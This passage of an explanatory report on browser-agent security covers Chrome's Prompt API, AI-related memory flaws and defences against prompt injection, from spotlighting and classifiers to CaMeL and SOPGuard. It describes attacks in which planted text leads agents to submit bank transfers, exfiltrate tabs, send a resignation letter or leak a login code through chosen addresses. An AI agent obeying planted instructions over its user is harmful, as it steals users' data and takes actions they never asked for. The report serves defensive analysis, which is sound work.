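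A security review of the web app alone could have missed this flaw, because the same code was fairly harmless when it ran in a tab. When a company adds an assistant to a browser, it also has to check every existing feature that can change the environment the assistant runs in.

### Chrome's Prompt API

Chrome also lets websites use a language model directly, through an interface called the Prompt API. It gives a page's scripts access to Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's device. Extensions have been able to use the API since June 2025. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) announced Google's plan to open it to websites in Chrome 148, which reached users in May 2026.

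Chrome for Developers' *The Prompt API* (2025) explains how a page can check whether the model is available, open a session with its own instructions, and submit text, images or audio. The model replies only in text, but the page can force the reply into a set format, such as true or false. Chrome downloads the model when a site first uses it. The computer needs at least 22 GB of free disk space, and either more than 4 GB of graphics memory or 16 GB of ordinary memory with four processor cores.

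The permission rules are lenient. MDN's *Prompt API*, a reference page for web developers, lists an encrypted connection and a recent interaction with the page as conditions for starting a session. The second condition stops pages from using the model's resources without any user activity, but a user who clicks on a menu hasn't agreed to let the site run a language model. A frame from another origin can use the API only if the page around it grants access.

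The API doesn't let a hotel site read a user's mail, because the model receives only what the page's script supplies and the same-origin policy still applies. But a site that passes guest reviews to the model has to guard against instructions planted in them, and its developers may have less experience with such attacks than a browser company has. Chromium's guidelines also call for making it obvious to people when they are looking at model output, which Chrome can't easily ensure when the website displays the answer.

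The risk is greater with extensions, which can access many sites. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two small browser agents that researchers built as extensions and ran on Gemini Nano. In one test, a comment under a news article led an agent to fill in and submit a transfer form on a bank's page in another tab. In a second test, an agent sent the contents of the other open tabs to an outside server. One version of the planted text failed in all five attempts, while others succeeded in all five.

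Mint Security acknowledges that it found no vulnerability in Chrome and attacked only extensions it had written. It compares these extensions to products such as Comet and Claude for Chrome, but its agents ran on every page the user opened without being asked, which makes an attack much easier. The tests do show that running a model locally does not protect against data theft. The agent sent the data straight to the attacker's server, even though none of it went to Google.

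#### The W3C review

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for new web features, couldn't agree on the API. Cáceres (2025) set out its members' concerns in November. One was that two cooperating sites could tell they had the same visitor by watching the progress of the model's download. This side channel between origins reveals the person's identity rather than what they typed.

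The reviewers also worried that sites might use visitors' computers to cut their own costs, much as some pages have secretly mined cryptocurrency. They warned that browsers might need new code to parse JSON Schema, the notation a page uses to describe the format of an answer. That code could create new ways to attack the browser.

Google's launch notice listed the review's status as "Issues addressed". Rick Byers of Google replied that 14 issues were still open and had received little comment. He later accepted that the team had dealt with the three that should have delayed the launch and that the others could wait.

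#### Mozilla's objection and Google's reply

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes the API mainly because it fears that websites will come to depend on one company's model. CyberInsider reports that Mozilla engineer Jake Archibald warned of "severe negative consequences" for compatibility between browsers. He gave the example of his home announcements, which he had set up to be read out in a British voice. A Hacker News commenter quotes him as writing, "The Gemini model I was using initially responded in a very US-American way". When he told it about the British voice, it produced a bad imitation, and he had to adjust his instructions again. Another model would probably need different adjustments, so developers may write for the model they know and neglect the rest.

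Archibald also objected to Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which developers have to accept. The policy forbids some legal content, and he thought it was unclear who would be responsible if a visitor's text broke the rules. Domenic Denicola, a former Google engineer who had worked on the API's design, supported the launch but agreed that the policy doesn't suit a web interface.

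Byers acknowledged the risk of dependence on one model. He argued that if the web didn't support such features, people and businesses would move to closed systems such as chatbot apps. He also said Chrome could deliberately break a model's quirks if websites began to rely on them.

This is mostly a dispute about competition, but it also affects security. If thousands of sites depend on how one version of Gemini Nano behaves, Google may hesitate to replace it quickly, even with a version that resists planted instructions better. Byers's promise would help only if Google were willing to disrupt those sites.

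Microsoft had planned to offer the API in Edge with its own model. In May, Alex Russell of the Edge team said that Edge would switch the API off for now, because he doubted that sites would work reliably across different models. On 22 May the group that approves new features for Chromium's page engine asked Google's team what it could deliver within three to six months. The group wanted a public test suite, a willingness to make breaking changes, an open-source implementation and shared reports of compatibility problems, but it asked for nothing that deals with planted instructions.

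### Memory flaws in Chrome's AI code

Chromium's concern about unsafe languages has proved justified. Chrome's 2026 releases fixed several memory errors in components that run models or support AI features. Lists from FreeBSD and Debian, two operating system projects, and from the security companies Mondoo (2026) and Averlon include the following examples:

| Chrome release | Component | Severity according to Chromium |
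|---|---|---|
| 146 (10 March) | WebML | 1 critical, 2 high |
| 146 (10 March) | Agents | 1 high |
| 146 (10 March) | WebMCP | 1 high |
| 147, judging by the flaws' numbers | WebML | 2 critical, 2 high |
| 147 | PrivateAI | 1 medium |
| 148 (update of 12 May) | WebML | 1 critical |
| 149 | Glic | 2, one of them medium |
| 149 | Actor | 1 |

WebML accounts for eight of these flaws, four of them critical. It lets web pages run machine-learning models through the browser, so Chromium's warning about models as complex formats applies to it. These models needn't be language models, and WebML would need protection even in a browser without an assistant. Glic is Google's internal name for Gemini in Chrome, and Actor is the code Chrome's agent uses to carry out actions. WebMCP lets a web page offer tools to an agent.

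Most of the flaws are either buffer overflows, the out-of-bounds writes that the rule of 2 guards against, or use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Attackers have exploited both types in browsers for decades, and training a model against prompt injection does not remove them.

Severity ratings for the same flaw can differ a lot. Averlon's *CVE-2026-10990* gives one of the Glic flaws 9.6 out of 10 on the scale most of the industry uses, while Chromium rates it only "medium". The flaw might let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after taking over a renderer by some other means. Averlon's *CVE-2026-5874* reports the same disagreement about the PrivateAI flaw, which requires the user to make particular gestures in the browser. Chromium's lower ratings probably reflect these conditions. But the Chrome team already assumes that attackers can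 take over a renderer, so the condition on the Glic flaw reduces the risk less than it might seem to.

The examples are too few to show what share of Chrome's vulnerabilities comes from AI code. At least 5 of the 29 security fixes in the March release were for AI code. The May update had 79 fixes and Chrome 152, released in August, had 327, according to Chrome Releases (2026). Critical flaws also continue to appear in code unrelated to AI, such as the graphics component ANGLE.

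### Delayed updates in browsers based on Chromium

Edge, Comet and many other browsers use Chromium's code, so they can inherit its flaws. When Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, the companies behind these browsers have to add the fix to their own versions, test it and deliver it to users. Because Chromium's source code is public, attackers can study the change in the meantime and try to work out what it repairs.

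Google limits this danger by restricting the details of a bug until most users, presumably Chrome's, have the fix. Google says on Chrome Releases that it will keep the restriction for longer if the bug is in a third-party library that other projects also depend on and haven't yet fixed. That extension may not protect users of a browser derived from Chromium when the bug is in Chromium's own code.

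How much a delay matters depends on the component. An outside researcher reported the critical WebML flaw on 10 February, and Chrome 146 fixed it a month later. A derived browser still on version 145 in April would probably have remained vulnerable unless its developers had copied the fix into the older version. A flaw in Glic matters much less to a browser that leaves out Gemini. A browser's version number is therefore only a rough guide to its safety.

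A company that sells an AI browser has to keep up with these fixes while repairing its own agent. If it falls behind, an attacker may be able to use a known memory flaw and ignore the model. The company also has to watch for new features. During the Prompt API dispute, Byers suggested that Chromium leave features of this kind off until each derived browser chooses to enable them.

Some flaws can be fixed without users updating their software. When Arkose Labs blocked the old CAPTCHA on its server, it closed that route into the Claude extension for everyone, including people with an old version of the extension. A memory flaw in the browser's code usually remains exploitable until the user's browser installs the update and restarts.

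## Defences that rely on models

An update can fix a memory flaw in a browser, but no update has yet made a language model reliably ignore planted text. Browser makers therefore combine several defences, each of which stops some attacks. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google does this for Chrome's agent. Ordinary code enforces some protections, such as limits on which origins the agent can use. Others work only if a model judges correctly: marking untrusted text, training on known attacks, scanning pages with a classifier, and having a second model review the agent's actions.

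### Marking untrusted text and training on known attacks

Spotlighting is a way of telling a model which parts of its context to trust. A product might put markers around the text of a web page and instruct the model to read that text without obeying it. Spotlighting's effect depends entirely on how the model responds to the markers, because it doesn't remove anything from the page or block any action. Google uses such techniques on Chrome's planner, the model that decides the agent's next action, to make it strongly prefer instructions from the user and developers over anything on a page. Microsoft also uses spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

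Spotlighting is easy to add because it doesn't require retraining the model. But a model can correctly identify a passage as part of a hotel review and still act on it. The review might claim that guests have to confirm a code from their email before the site shows prices. An agent looking for the price could treat this as a fact about the site and open the user's email. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but this doesn't help much when the attack looks like part of the requested task. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated prompt sandwiching with planted text of this kind in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

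Developers can also train the model on examples of planted instructions, each paired with the behaviour they want, until it mostly ignores such instructions. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks in this way. Such training adds no extra step when the model reads a page, but the model's resistance depends on how closely a new attack resembles the training examples, and an attacker can keep changing the wording.

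Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained, and then only against those kinds of attack.

### Page classifiers

A page classifier is a separate model that takes the content of a page and estimates whether someone wrote it to manipulate the agent. Chrome runs one on every page its agent reads, while the planner works out the next step. If the classifier detects an attack, Chrome stops the agent from acting on that content. Unlike spotlighting, a classifier that detects the attack therefore helps even if the text has already manipulated the planner.

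Classifiers miss attacks that look like ordinary writing. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because the attack's instructions seemed to be addressed to an employee. One attack that Nasr and colleagues produced against a detector presented deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting. Some offices do have odd rules like that, so a detector would need a way to check whether this one was real.

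A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages. Suppose two pages in a million contain an attack, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand. Even if it caught every attack, it would raise about 500 false alarms per attack. Frequent false alarms could drive users away from the agent, so the company offering it will probably accept some missed attacks to reduce them.

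Parker acknowledges that Chrome's classifier can't flag everything and presents it as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Detectors could therefore help a good deal at present, since most of the planted text that Google and Unit 42 found on the live web was crude.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic is a second model, built with Gemini, that reviews each action the planner proposes before Chrome carries it out. It compares metadata about the action with the user's stated goal, then approves or rejects the action. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and can revise its plan. If its proposals keep failing, the planner can return control to the user.

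In the Comet attack, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion and the agent went on to open Gmail. To stop this, a critic would only have had to determine that summarising a discussion doesn't require the user's mail, which is much easier than recognising the Reddit comment as an attack.

Google designed the critic never to receive unfiltered web content, so an attacker can't address it directly. The planner and the critic are both based on Gemini and may have the same weaknesses. If both read the page, one well-written malicious review might fool both. Parker says the design draws partly on the dual-LLM pattern, an earlier proposal to keep a privileged model away from untrusted text.

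An attacker may still be able to reach the critic indirectly, because the critic's input includes the planner's output, which Chromium's own guidelines would treat as under the attacker's control. How much a hijacked planner could pass on depends on what the metadata contains, which Parker doesn't specify. A site name and action type leave little room for text that could manipulate the critic, whereas a free-text explanation would leave a lot. The feedback after a rejection might also help a hijacked planner find a version of the action that the critic accepts.

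The critic's narrow view is also a weakness, because the critic can't check the facts behind an action. If a user asks for the best-rated hotel in a town and planted text leads the planner to pick a bad one, the booking still looks exactly like what the user asked for. LayerX's puzzle page and the event registration that revealed a user's union membership might get past the critic for the same reason.

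A vague request, such as "deal with my email", also gives the critic little to compare an action with. Because the critic reviews actions, it presumably does nothing about a summary that contains a fraudster's phone number.

The critic still seems a sensible addition, particularly against attacks that divert the agent from a clearly stated task. But Parker doesn't report attack success rates with and without it, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps.

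### Automated red-teaming at Google and OpenAI

Google has automated part of the red-teaming of Chrome's agent, which means attacking its own product to find weaknesses. Security researchers write initial attacks, and language models produce variations on them. Google's system then places these attacks on malicious test sites in a sandbox and records whether they succeed. It prioritizes attacks through content that can reach many people, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm, such as by triggering payments or stealing credentials. Engineers can track the attack success rate to see whether a change to the product has made the agent more vulnerable.

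OpenAI went further for ChatGPT Atlas by training a model to be the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The process works roughly like this:

1. The attacking model writes a candidate text to plant.
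2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would behave if it came across the text, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this to revise the text, and repeats the simulation several times before choosing a final version.
4. Training strengthens the behaviour that led to successful attacks.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the browser agent against the attacks that succeeded.

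Reinforcement learning suits the search for attacks because an attack may take many steps and its success becomes clear only at the end. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that some of its strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

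This approach is closer to the training that worked in image recognition, because the attacks change as the agent does. OpenAI's attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. But the agent learns only from the attacks this attacker finds, and people may find others. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

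OpenAI released a newly trained agent to all Atlas users. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the instructions planted in the demonstration email and alerted the user. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Detecting one known email is weak evidence that it had, for the same reason that a failed repeat of the Comet attack was weak evidence. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, so outside researchers can no longer test whether the update worked.

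OpenAI wrote in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams that target people. The company hopes to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Its assessment agrees with David C's prediction for the NCSC, and is somewhat more credible because OpenAI was promoting a browser agent at the time and had a commercial reason to sound more confident.

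### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and revise the planted text until it works. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden output from the model, and the rest target prompt injection. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and one of the products they broke was made by Google.

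Their automated attacks repeat a simple cycle. A program proposes planted texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the most successful ones to write the next batch. In one version a language model varied the promising texts, and in another the researchers trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did for Atlas. More than 500 people also took part in the competition. These were the results of the automated attacks on some of the defences against prompt injection:

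| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the context | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
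| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The same defences had looked very effective against fixed attacks, which had a success rate as low as 1 per cent against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

MELON tries to detect planted instructions by running the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. MELON failed because an attacker who knows this can add a condition to the planted text, so that the agent follows it during the real task and ignores it when writing a summary. The agent's actions then differ between the two runs, so MELON doesn't detect the attack.

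The study assumes a strong attacker. The researchers used a lot of computing power, and their search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score as feedback. Someone attacking Chrome from outside wouldn't get that score, but they could install Chrome and observe which wordings work. The researchers didn't test the User Alignment Critic, and they studied each defence mainly on its own, though their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

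The percentages therefore don't carry over to Chrome or any other current browser. But the more general finding still seems to hold that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of how well a defence will resist a determined attacker. The model-improved attacks in SOPBench also support this finding.

### Attack success rates in system cards

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model, and Anthropic's are the most informative on prompt injection in browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor. The card also reports that, in tests without the safeguards Anthropic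 adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore become harder for outsiders to hijack and also more willing to help a user with bad intentions.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, from July 2026 figures, that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios when a set of safeguards called auto mode was on. Without those safeguards, the success rate was 3.7 per cent in a test with the model's extended reasoning switched on, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Auto mode checks what Claude reads for signs of prompt injection, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they happen. Google checks Chrome's agent at much the same two points.

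The Space Lab doesn't report how many attempts the attacker made per scenario. The 3.7 per cent figure is probably a share of attempts, because it doesn't match a whole number of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic classes the attackers in its browser test as adaptive.

The Decoder's headline overstates the result. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 129 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The scenarios are also Anthropic's own, and an attacker who targeted auto mode itself might do better.

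Anthropic's earlier results suggest that safeguards matter more than the choice of model. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it tested its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the rates are shares of all the attacks a model encountered, about 2,200 to 3,200 for each figure:

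| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, about two-fifths fewer attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 than against Sonnet 4. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by at least four-fifths for every model. Anthropic calls the attacker in these tests adaptive, but it combined known techniques, which is a weaker form of adaptation than designing an attack around a particular safeguard, as Nasr and colleagues did. Attacks designed that way could succeed considerably more often.

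Attack success rates also depend heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. A model's resistance to attacks in coding is therefore weak evidence of how well it will resist them as a browser agent.

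Other companies have published less that applies to browsers. In VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents, the only prompt injection test for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was an internal one that used known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI gave a single score and no figures for repeated attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on prompt injection.

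Because each company designs its own tests, a shared benchmark is more useful for comparing models. The security firm Gray Swan has one with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. The attacks appear to be fixed rather than adapted to each model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5 per cent and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0 per cent. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison that favours its own model, but the tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to dismiss. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra.

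### Repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may sound tolerable, but planting text costs almost nothing and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts and about 63 per cent after 100. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 100 attempts, a vendor would have to reduce *p* to about 0.01 per cent, far below the 1.4 per cent that Anthropic measured for Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards.

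Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which one attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, ten attempts 33.6 per cent and a hundred attempts 63 per cent. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in the graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If the attempts had been independent, the initial success rate of 17.8 per cent would have made success almost certain by then.

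The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks on an agent never succeed in half of all scenarios and succeed 2 per cent of the time in the other half. The average success rate is still 1 per cent per attempt. But after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 87 per cent of the vulnerable half, or about 43 per cent of all scenarios, compared with the 63 per cent the formula predicts. Such differences between scenarios always make the formula overestimate the attacker's success over repeated attempts.

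Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one. Later attempts then succeed more often than the first, and the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. The success rate of a single attempt with an old attack is then almost irrelevant, as it was for spotlighting.

Attempts on different people are also related, because users of one product usually share a model and filters. If 100,000 agents read a planted text and each has a 1 per cent chance of following it, the average number of successes is 1,000 whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the outcome depends mostly on the wording, most texts will fail with nearly everyone and a few will succeed with a large share of users. An attacker who finds one of the successful texts can copy it to other pages until the vendor notices and changes the model or its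 safeguards.

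## Defences enforced by code

If the same planted text works against thousands of users, a vendor can't rely on the model to ignore it. Some defences therefore use ordinary code to limit the consequences when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The code might keep untrusted text away from the part of an agent that chooses its actions, or stop private data from reaching another site. An attacker can't override the code's rules with persuasive text. But the code works only if its rules and information are correct, and several designs still get these from a model or the user.

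### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, they work as follows:

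1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model, which sees only that name, asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller puts the summary on the screen.

An instruction in the email to delete the inbox would reach only a model that can't delete anything. Willison lets the quarantined model answer the privileged one directly only when the controller can check that the answer is one of a fixed list of categories. Chromium's guidelines similarly let privileged code accept simple types from a model.

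Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user, for example by asking them to paste a scrambled copy of their private data into a website.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the problem with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return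 an attacker's address, and the assistant then sends the document to that address.

The attack changes the data flow (the values that go into the assistant's steps) but not the control flow (which steps the assistant takes and in what order). *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar case in which the quarantined model copies private notes into an email reply and the plan sends it. The dual-LLM pattern stops an attacker from adding a step, but not from changing what an approved step sends.

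CaMeL protects both. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values came from which others, and tags each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities and, like Hardy's capabilities, they tie permission to a particular thing rather than to the program as a whole.

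Suppose the program takes Bob's address from an email and sends him a reminder. The email is untrusted, so the address is too. A rule allows the assistant to send mail only to trusted recipients. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the interpreter can stop and ask the user, however persuasive the email was.

Separating the two models also improves privacy. The privileged model's provider sees only the user's request, and a smaller quarantined model could read the private mail on the user's own device.

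The CaMeL paper doesn't claim to have fully solved prompt injection. In a passage that Willison quotes, it acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and that frequent approval requests can wear them out. A company could write policies for its own mail assistant, but few people could write them for every website they visit.

### Committing to a plan before seeing the page

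A browser agent is harder to protect this way because it normally looks at the page before each step. It also takes actions such as clicking a point on the screen, which might open a menu on one page and delete an account on another.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible pages. Its plan might include steps for when a cookie banner is visible and for when it isn't. When the agent runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another model call compares the description with the condition in the plan, returning only true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo, a test in which agents use clearly defined tools such as email.

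Planted text can't add a step to such a plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes or where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's site.

The design leaves out CaMeL's rules about data, because a rule can't easily govern a click whose meaning depends on the page. The paper describes checking the quarantined model's answer against the page's code or against a second model, and it also describes attacks aimed at the weaknesses of both checks. The design therefore guarantees that the agent stays within the plan, but a mistaken description of the screen can still send it to the wrong place.

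### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for Chrome lets the planner read pages and limits which sites it can use. Parker explains that an attacker who controlled an unrestricted agent could in effect get around site isolation. Agent Origin Sets are meant to confine the agent to the origins a task needs. The full design works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent a task, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe site and putting them in a shopping cart.
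2. The planner proposes origins, and a gating function decides which are relevant to the task.
3. Chrome keeps two sets for the session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on pages from read-writable ones.
4. If a page contains an iframe whose origin isn't in either set, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.
5. If the planner wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic checks its relevance before Chrome adds it and opens the page. The same critic vets a page that moves to a new origin by itself.
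6. If the model has produced the address itself, ordinary code checks that it is a known, public one.

In the recipe example, the recipe site could be read-only and the shop read-writable. A comment on the recipe site then couldn't get the agent to post a reply there. The Comet attack would have failed if the gating function had blocked access to the user's mail as unnecessary for summarising a Reddit discussion.

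The last step deals with exfiltration through web addresses, which EchoLeak used. An address that contains a victim's login code is probably new, so it wouldn't be among the known public addresses. If Chrome compares whole addresses rather than just domains, the check should also stop the attack in which Trail of Bits got the agent to look up non-existent addresses under an approved domain.

The agent can still leak data through its choice of known addresses. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 public pages, numbered 000 to 999, on a site that the gating function accepts. Planted text could tell the agent to open the page that matches the first three digits of a six-digit login code, and then the page that matches the last three. Both addresses would pass the check, and the attacker would learn the whole code.

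#### How much the sets depend on a model

Code can enforce the sets even if an attacker has taken over the planner, but a model helps decide what goes into them. Parker describes the gating functions as trustworthy and says they aren't exposed to untrusted web content. That isolation makes them harder to manipulate, but they can still make mistakes. For example, if someone asks the agent to "sort out my trip", the airline, the bank and the mailbox could all seem relevant.

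Once the agent has read data from one permitted origin, the sets let it write that data to any read-writable origin. They also don't prevent harm within a single site, as when the Instagram message got an agent to collect snippets of other conversations.

The version Google first released tracked only the read-writable set. Parker doesn't explain whether the agent could read pages outside that set. In the University of Washington's tests a few weeks later, Chrome's agent read an embedded page from another origin, which suggests that the first version could at least read frames. In the bank-page attack, the hostile page would probably have been read-writable because the user had asked the agent to work on it. The attack would still have been possible if the first version didn't hide the bank's frame.

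Google may have added the read-only set since then. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, October 2026) describes Chrome's agent as hiding unrelated frames, but it cites Parker's December 2025 post for this, so it isn't independent evidence that the full design has shipped.

### SOPGuard

Wang and colleagues developed SOPGuard to restore something like the same-origin policy for agents. It doesn't restrict which sites the agent visits. It tracks where the agent's data came from and interrupts when the agent is about to type it into a different origin. Wang and colleagues built it into BrowserOS, where it does four things:

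1. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the page's origin as its label.
2. **Propagation.** When the model produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used. The new text receives the labels of all those items.
3. **Comparison.** When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
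4. **Confirmation.** If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and displays both origins to the user, who can approve or deny the action.

If *J* is the set of stored items that the model used for a new text *x*, and *O*ⱼ is the set of labels on item *j*, the labels of *x* are:

*O*ₓ = ⋃ *O*ⱼ, for all *j* in *J*

SOPGuard interrupts the agent before it writes *x* to a page with origin *o*ₖ if:

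∃ *o* ∈ *O*ₓ such that *o* ≠ *o*ₖ

In words, at least one label on the text differs from the origin of the page that would receive it.

In the bank-page attack, the hostile page might be at `https://recipes.example` and contain a frame from `https://bank.example`. SOPGuard should label the recipe text and the bank text with their respective origins. The user asks for a summary, and the model uses both texts, so the summary's labels are {`https://recipes.example`, `https://bank.example`}. Planted text then gets the agent to type the summary into the attacker's form. Because the form's origin, `https://recipes.example`, differs from the bank's label, SOPGuard asks the user whether to allow this. If the user refuses, the bank data stays out of the form.

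This works only if the bank text has the bank's label. Wang and colleagues write that the page-reading tools label text with the current page's origin, which here is the recipe site. They don't explain how an embedded frame gets its own label, although they report that SOPGuard stopped every leak in their tests with frames.

#### What the zero violation rate means

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate in SOPBench to 0.00, both with and without planted instructions, and made tasks take between 2.07 and 5.79 per cent longer. This is impressive, given that BrowserOS alone had leaked data in every test with frames. But Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approves it, and they don't explain how the pop-ups were answered in these tests. The result therefore shows that SOPGuard interrupted the leaks, but leaves open whether real users would have refused them.

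SOPGuard's labels are another weak point, because it relies on the model to identify which stored items went into a new text. CaMeL's interpreter tracks this in code. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by giving every new text the labels of everything the agent had read, but a user who had visited a bank in the morning would then get a warning about almost every form they filled in that afternoon.

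Wang and colleagues therefore measured how closely the model's set of labels matched the correct set. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of labels the two sets share by the number of distinct labels across both. A perfect answer scores 1, and naming only one of two correct origins scores 0.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with text from 2 to 10 origins. GPT-5.4-mini did worse, but stayed above 0.9 with up to 8 origins.

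A labelling error is harmless if the remaining labels still trigger a warning. For example, if the agent types text from a bank and a recipe site into a third site, either source's label is enough. The error is dangerous when only the receiving page's label remains, because no warning appears. This would happen if the agent typed a summary of both texts into the recipe site and the model named only the recipe text as its source.

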